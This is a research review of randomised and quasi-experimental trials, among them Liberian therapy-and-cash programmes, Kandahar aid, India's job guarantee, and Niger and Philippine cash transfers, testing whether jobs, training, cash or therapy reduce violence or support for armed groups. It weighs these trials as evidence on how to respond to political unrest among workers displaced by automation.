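Trials of cash payments have found modest effects on political attitudes. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month whether or not they found work. Recipients later reported more trust in other people and in public institutions than a comparison group did, but fewer than a third of the recipients answered the survey. In an American trial that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others received $50. David Broockman, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues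 found that the larger payment barely changed recipients' political views or participation. Both trials took place in societies where most people had work, and both were far too small to detect an effect on political violence, which is rare.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer found that in the weeks after the payment, property crime fell by roughly a tenth, incidents involving drugs or alcohol rose by about as much, and violent crime did not change. This again suggests that cash reduces theft more reliably than it reduces violence.

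A basic income could also create a new risk, because a government might not be able to keep paying it. If taxes on AI companies funded it, the funding would depend on their profits. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would take roughly 10 per cent of GDP, so halving the payment would cut spending by about 5 per cent of GDP. European countries had about four events of unrest a year when they made cuts of that size, almost three times as many as when spending was rising.

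## Jobs, training and cash programmes tested against violence

Governments and aid agencies have also offered jobs, training, cash or therapy to people likely to join armed groups. In a few places, researchers measured whether violence, or support for it, fell afterwards. Most of these programmes ran in poor countries that were at war or had recently been, and none was designed for people displaced by automation. They are still the most direct evidence on whether work or money keeps people out of armed groups, because many of them assigned help by lottery.

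### Ex-fighters and street criminals in Liberia

After Liberia's civil wars ended in 2003, many former fighters lived off illegal mining or occupied rubber plantations. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (2016), Blattman and Annan studied about 1,100 such men. A charity offered some of them farm training, counselling, and tools and supplies to start farming, at a cost of about $1,275 per man.

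Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted the offer were farming more, earning more from it and spending about a fifth fewer hours on illegal work. Most had cut back on illegal work without giving it up, which fits poorly with theories that treat crime or fighting as a full-time occupation.

During the study, war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, and recruiters came to Liberia looking for mercenaries. Men who had been through the programme showed less interest in fighting. No other trial has come as close to measuring recruitment into a war, although Blattman and Annan recorded the men's interest and their dealings with recruiters, not actual fighting.

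Blattman also helped to run a trial of therapy and cash in Monrovia, the capital. Recruiters approached about 1,500 men who were homeless, used drugs or spent their time in places known for crime, and 999 agreed to take part. They were 25 on average and earned about $68 a month, and 38 per cent had belonged to an armed group (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan, 2017, *Reducing Crime and Violence*). One lottery offered about half of them eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice their automatic thoughts and practise reacting differently. A second lottery gave about half of them $200, so some men got both, some got one and some got neither.

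The men met for therapy in groups of 20, three times a week. Most of the facilitators were former fighters or criminals themselves. The men practised controlling their anger and planning ahead, and did things that people who see themselves as outcasts avoid, such as walking into a bank.

The researchers combined drug selling, theft, fighting, carrying a weapon, arrests, hostility and abuse of a partner into one index. Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, interviewed 833 of the men a decade later. Another 103 had died. The table shows the difference between each group and the men who got neither therapy nor cash, in standard deviations.

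| Offer | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.25 | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.20 (borderline) |
| $200 in cash | −0.08 (could be chance) | +0.13 (could be chance) | −0.08 (could be chance) |
| Therapy, then cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Cash alone had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from chance. Most men put it into petty trading, and within a year theft, illness or the authorities had put an end to most of these businesses. Therapy followed by cash worked at every survey. In 2017 the researchers called the cash crucial, suggesting it let the men eat, dress decently and stay off the street while they practised their new habits. The ten-year results weaken that argument, because therapy alone did nearly as well and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Of 30 scholars who made predictions before the last survey,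 almost all expected therapy alone to have no effect after ten years.

The benefit went almost entirely to the quarter of men with the worst records at the start. Their index fell by 0.9 standard deviations with therapy and 1.25 with therapy and cash, while it barely changed for everyone else. Ten years later, men who got no help reported about 1.8 thefts or robberies every two weeks, and men who had therapy, with or without cash, reported about half as many. If the effect held steady between surveys, each man who received both committed some 200 fewer crimes over the decade, at a cost of $530 per man, or less than $3 for each crime prevented.

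The men reported all these figures themselves, and therapy may have taught them what to say. To check their answers, a Liberian researcher spent several days getting to know some of the respondents after the one-year survey. He made 240 assessments, which matched the survey answers about 80 per cent of the time, and men who had received therapy did not seem to hide more than the others. Therapy did not reduce violent deaths, and none of the seven items is political. The government had worried about these men partly because others like them had joined riots and election violence, but the trial cannot show whether therapy would prevent that.

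### A grant in Uganda and a payment in Kandahar

Uganda's government ran a much more generous programme in the north, where a long insurgency had ended in about 2006. Young adults applied in groups for grants to start trades such as carpentry and tailoring, and 265 of the 535 groups won one in a lottery. The average grant was $382 a person, roughly a year's income. Blattman, Fiala and Martinez (2013), in *Credit Constraints, Occupational Choice, and the Process of Development*, followed 2,675 applicants and found that after four years the winners worked 17 per cent more and earned 41 per cent more than the losers.

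The researchers found almost no effect on aggression, on disputes with the authorities, or on support for violent protests and participation in them, although a gain of that size should have reduced violence if higher pay makes people less violent. At two years, aggression had fallen by half among men and risen by half among women, but both differences had disappeared by the fourth year. *The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* reports that the economic gains had also disappeared after nine years, because the people who had lost the lottery had caught up in employment and earnings.

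The Ugandan result is strong evidence against the belief that underemployment by itself makes young people dangerous, but weaker evidence about rebel recruitment, because the rebels had left the country by then.

In 2016 the Taliban were recruiting in Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, and generally paid fighters there $15 to $25 a month, though many went without regular pay. Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020), in *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, tested a programme run there by the charity Mercy Corps on 2,597 people with an average age of 20. More than a third were women, about half had fled fighting, and more than three-quarters had earned nothing, after expenses, in the previous month. One lottery offered three or six months of vocational training, and another offered a single payment of $75 by mobile phone. Because of clerical errors, only 1,168 people could enter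 the second lottery, and 586 of them won.

Nobody in Kandahar could safely tell a stranger that he would shelter a Taliban fighter, so the researchers used a spinner that only the respondent could see. Respondents had to answer yes on a sixth of spins, no on another sixth, and truthfully on the rest. This let the researchers estimate the share who would shelter a fighter without learning what any one person thought. If 30 per cent of all answers are yes, forced answers account for 16.7 percentage points. The other 13.3 points come from the two-thirds who answered truthfully, so the true share is 13.3 divided by 66.7, or 20 per cent.

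Training had little effect. Eight months after the programme, trainees were about 5 percentage points more likely than others to have earned some cash in the past month, but their support for the Taliban and the government had not changed. Cash reduced support for the Taliban at first, but the effect soon reversed. Two weeks after the payment, recipients' support for the Taliban relative to the government was 12.8 points lower. By then they were spending most of the money on rent, food and school costs. At eight months, people who had received cash without training were 10.8 points more willing to help the Taliban, relative to the government, than similar people who had received nothing. They were also angrier with the government and had more disputes with the police.

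Lyall and colleagues report that cash combined with training had a lasting benefit for the government, which they put at 16.7 points. That figure is the difference between the effect of cash on trained people and its effect on untrained people. Cash moved the untrained 10.8 points towards the Taliban, so it moved the trained only about 6 points towards the government, which is probably too small a shift to distinguish from chance. The evidence that one-off cash backfired is stronger than the evidence that cash and training together won people over.

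The researchers think aid changes people's opinion of the government mainly by showing whether it is committed to them. Months in a government-owned training centre would show commitment, while a single text message announcing money from a foreign donor would not. They call this argument speculative, and it was not in their plan for the study. They measured support, not violence.

### India's job guarantee

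In 2006 India began guaranteeing every rural household up to 100 days a year of public work at the minimum wage. The scheme came to cost around 1 per cent of GDP and covered about 70 per cent of the population. The government hoped, among other things, that it would weaken the Maoist insurgency, which over time had affected more than 160 districts, many of them forested and home to tribal communities. Researchers have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether it did.

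The poorest districts got the scheme first, so Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann compared districts just poor enough to start early with those that just missed the cut-off, which should have been much alike. Soon after the scheme began, the early starters had more violence, more police operations and more insurgent attacks on civilians. Khanna and Zimmermann think that villagers who now saw some benefit from the state started passing information to the police, who went after the insurgents, and that the insurgents punished villagers in return. The scheme paid out little money in its chaotic first months, so the promise of work may have mattered more than the wages.

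This is nearly the opposite of what Berman and colleagues suggested about Iraq, where poorer households may have sold information for less money. Both could be true if some people give information in return for payment and others give it because they are governed decently.

*(When) Do Antipoverty Programs Reduce Violence?* (Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur, 2017) found a large long-run reduction in Maoist violence, using the scheme's staggered start and incidents reported in the local-language press. According to UC Merced's *Dasgupta in International Organization* (2017), the reduction occurred only where the state was capable enough to run the scheme. Places with competent administrators may also have had competent police, so better policing could explain part of the reduction.

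Thiemo Fetzer found that failed monsoons lowered farm wages and raised conflict in India, but that they no longer had this effect once the public work scheme existed. Public work at a fixed wage acts as insurance because it stops pay from collapsing in bad years, and few people take it in good ones. The Century Foundation's *Reducing Climate Shocks in India through Social Insurance*, which describes an early version of the research, reports that conflict fell by 30 to 50 per cent, starting about two years after the scheme began.

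Timing explains most of the disagreement, because Khanna and Zimmermann measured the first months and the others measured the following years. In Sustainable Security's *Development for Peace* (2017), Khanna and Zimmermann themselves credit the scheme with helping to reduce the conflict dramatically.

The size of the long-run effect is less certain. The scheme covered all rural districts by 2008, only about two years after it reached the first ones, and after that there were no districts without it to compare against. From about 2009, the government also sent large numbers of extra police and paramilitary troops into Maoist areas, which may have reduced violence too. This is less of a problem for Fetzer's result, because extra police would not obviously change how violence responds to rain. But an insurgency that is already losing may respond less to any influence, including rain.

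### When aid attracts attacks

In the Philippines, Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston studied a programme that paid for small projects chosen by villagers, such as roads and wells. Only the poorer municipalities qualified. Those just poor enough to qualify suffered many more conflict casualties than those that just missed out. Most of the difference arose while the projects were still being planned.

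Insurgents have a reason to attack an aid project before it succeeds. Suppose a commander with 200 fighters expects to lose 30 of them if a new road is built, because grateful villagers will inform on them or stop feeding them. If he would lose only 10 by attacking and driving the engineers away, he will attack. If the road had so much support that burning the bulldozers would turn the whole valley against him and he would lose 40, he would leave it alone. On this reasoning, rebels are most likely to attack aid that threatens them and that they can still stop.

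The same three researchers then studied cash payments. The Philippine government paid poor families who sent their children to school and to health checks, and a lottery among 130 villages decided which were paid first. In the first nine months, villages receiving payments had substantially fewer conflict incidents than those still waiting, and the insurgents lost influence there. A plausible reason is that the money went straight to families, so the rebels had no building site to attack.

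Cash transfers are not always safe, as a programme in Niger shows. The government gave cash to randomly chosen villages, and *Cash and Conflict* (Premand and Rohner, 2024) found that this did not reduce conflict. The working-paper version covers nearly 4,000 villages over seven years. In the short term, conflict events became more likely by 0.63 percentage points, or about six more for every thousand villages, and attacks by foreign rebel groups accounted for much of the increase. A group based across a border has less to lose by angering villagers in Niger, and it recruits mostly elsewhere, so making those villagers better off would not leave it short of men. Some of the measured increase may also have arisen because programme staff made attacks in these villages more likely to reach the news.

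Premand and Rohner name looting as another possible cause. If an armed group took a tenth of a $20 monthly payment to each of 1,000 households, it would collect $2,000 a month, enough to hire about 100 fighters at the wages the Taliban paid in Kandahar. Armed groups also tax the contractors who deliver aid and supplies. Congressional investigators reported in 2010 that trucking firms supplying American bases in Afghanistan were paying for protection, and that some of the money probably reached the Taliban.

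Christoph Zürcher reviewed 19 studies of aid and violence in 2017 and concluded that aid in conflict zones was more likely to increase violence than reduce it. Aid seemed to help only in areas that were already fairly secure, and it did harm where armed groups stole or sabotaged it. This fits India, where the scheme worked in places the state could administer. Cramer quotes a 2010 review by Oliver Walton, who judged the case for using youth employment schemes alone to reduce conflict "extremely weak".

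The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Place and scale | Test | Effect on violence or support for it | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public jobs | India, all rural districts | Staggered start | More violence at first, then less | Several years |
| Training alone | Kandahar, 2,597 people | Lottery | None on support for the Taliban | 8 months |
| Training with farm supplies | Liberia, about 1,100 ex-fighters | Lottery | Less illegal work, less interest in mercenary work | 14 months |
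| One-off cash | Kandahar, 1,168 people | Lottery | Brief shift to the government, then reversal | 8 months |
| One-off cash | Monrovia, 999 men | Lottery | None detectable | 10 years |
| One-off cash for a trade | Uganda, 535 groups | Lottery | None on aggression or violent protest | 4 years |
| Regular cash | Philippines, 130 villages | Lottery | Fewer incidents | 9 months |
| Regular cash | Niger, nearly 4,000 villages | Lottery | More attacks in the short term | Up to 7 years |
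| Cash with training | Kandahar, part of the same trial | Lottery | Small shift to the government, possibly chance | 8 months |
| Therapy | Monrovia, same trial | Lottery | Less crime and fighting, borderline after a decade | 10 years |
| Therapy with cash | Monrovia, same trial | Lottery | Less crime and fighting throughout | 10 years |

The studies in the table measure different outcomes. Those in India, Niger and the Philippines counted attacks, the Kandahar study measured sympathies, and the Monrovia index consists mostly of ordinary crime. A programme design that appears most effective on one measure may therefore have no effect on another.

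### Payments still to come

In the Liberian farm programme, some men never received their supplies and expected a later cash payment instead. Blattman and Annan found that these men cut back on illegal work and dealings with mercenary recruiters more than the other participants did.

A future payment can discourage a man from leaving to fight because he loses it if he goes, whereas he keeps the training he has already finished. Suppose a recruiter's offer is worth $150 more to him than staying at home. If he already has $150 worth of farm tools, he can sell them and take the money to war. If the charity will instead pay him $150 next month, but only if he is there to collect it, leaving costs him as much as he would gain. The tools still give him some reason to stay, because by selling them he gives up what they would have earned, but how much they would have earned depends on the harvest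 and his skill as a farmer.

Whether people could expect further payments explains several of the other results. Recipients in Kandahar were told clearly that they would get no more than the $75, and its effect on their sympathies had reversed by the second survey. The Ugandan grants were also paid all at once. India's job guarantee, by contrast, renews every year, and the Philippine payments continued only while families met the conditions. In Brazil, unemployment insurance reduced crime among laid-off men only while the payments lasted.

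The argument that expecting future payments discourages violence is stronger than the evidence for it. The Liberian men who had to wait for their money were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from the others in some way. No trial has yet compared violence among similar people offered the same sum either at once or in instalments. The therapy in Monrovia still had effects ten years later, although nobody was promising the men anything, so a change in habits can apparently achieve partly the same result. In Niger, the prospect of more cash did not protect villages from attackers who were not going to receive any of it.

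A government that relies on future payments to influence behaviour also needs people to believe the payments will continue. If they stop, the Kandahar experience suggests that people may end up angrier than if they had received nothing.

### Rich countries without insurgents

Rich countries have few armed groups that could sabotage a job centre or tax a benefit payment, so aid there would not backfire in the main way it did in the Philippines and Niger. For the same reason, the main benefit of the Liberian farm programme, keeping men away from recruiters, would be small there.

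The closest trials in a rich country took place in Chicago and measured arrests and shootings. In 2012 the criminologist Sara Heller studied 1,634 teenagers from violent neighbourhoods who had applied for an eight-week summer job. Places were assigned by lottery, and the winners had 43 per cent fewer arrests for violent crime over the next 16 months. Most of the difference appeared after the job had ended, so keeping the teenagers busy does not fully explain it. Heller and others also tested Becoming a Man, a school programme that teaches small groups to slow down and think before they react, on nearly 5,000 students. Blattman and colleagues note that arrests fell by about half during the programme but that the effect faded soon afterwards.

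Chicago has also tried combining jobs with therapy for adults at very high risk. Monica Bhatt, Heller and colleagues reported in 2024 on 2,456 men, some of whom won an 18-month job with therapy. Those who did not were the victims of 11 shootings or killings per 100 men within 20 months. The programme made no clear difference to the combined measure of serious violence that the researchers had chosen in advance. Arrests for shootings and killings fell by 65 per cent, but that result could have been chance after the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

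These participants have little in common with a 50-year-old translator who has lost her clients to software. The Monrovia therapy worked for the most violent quarter of the men and did almost nothing for the rest, and nearly all displaced office workers would resemble the less violent men. Suppose 10 million displaced workers include 30 political offenders a year, as in the earlier estimate with a relative risk of 3. Therapy and cash at Liberian prices would cost $5.3 billion. If that halved the number of offenders for ten years, it would prevent 150 offences at about $35 million each. The programme would cost many times more in a rich country. Recruiters in Monrovia could find high-risk men on particular street corners, but nobody knows how to identify a future lone attacker among millions of people looking for work.

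No trial in a rich country has measured whether a job, a training course, a payment or therapy prevents political violence by people who have lost their work, and an ordinary trial would be too small to do so. If one person in a million commits such an offence each year, researchers would need about 47 million people in the programme and 47 million outside it to have a good chance of detecting that it halved the rate. They can measure grievance, isolation and trust instead, though these are only loosely linked to violence.

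In 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a guaranteed job to everyone who had been out of work for a long time in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner used a lottery to decide who started first. Participants had more income, felt more included and thought they had a better standing in society. People still waiting to start also reported feeling better, months before they had earned anything. The experiment involved only a few dozen people, and the rest of the country had plenty of jobs, so it cannot show whether a guarantee would have the same effects where most people had lost their work.
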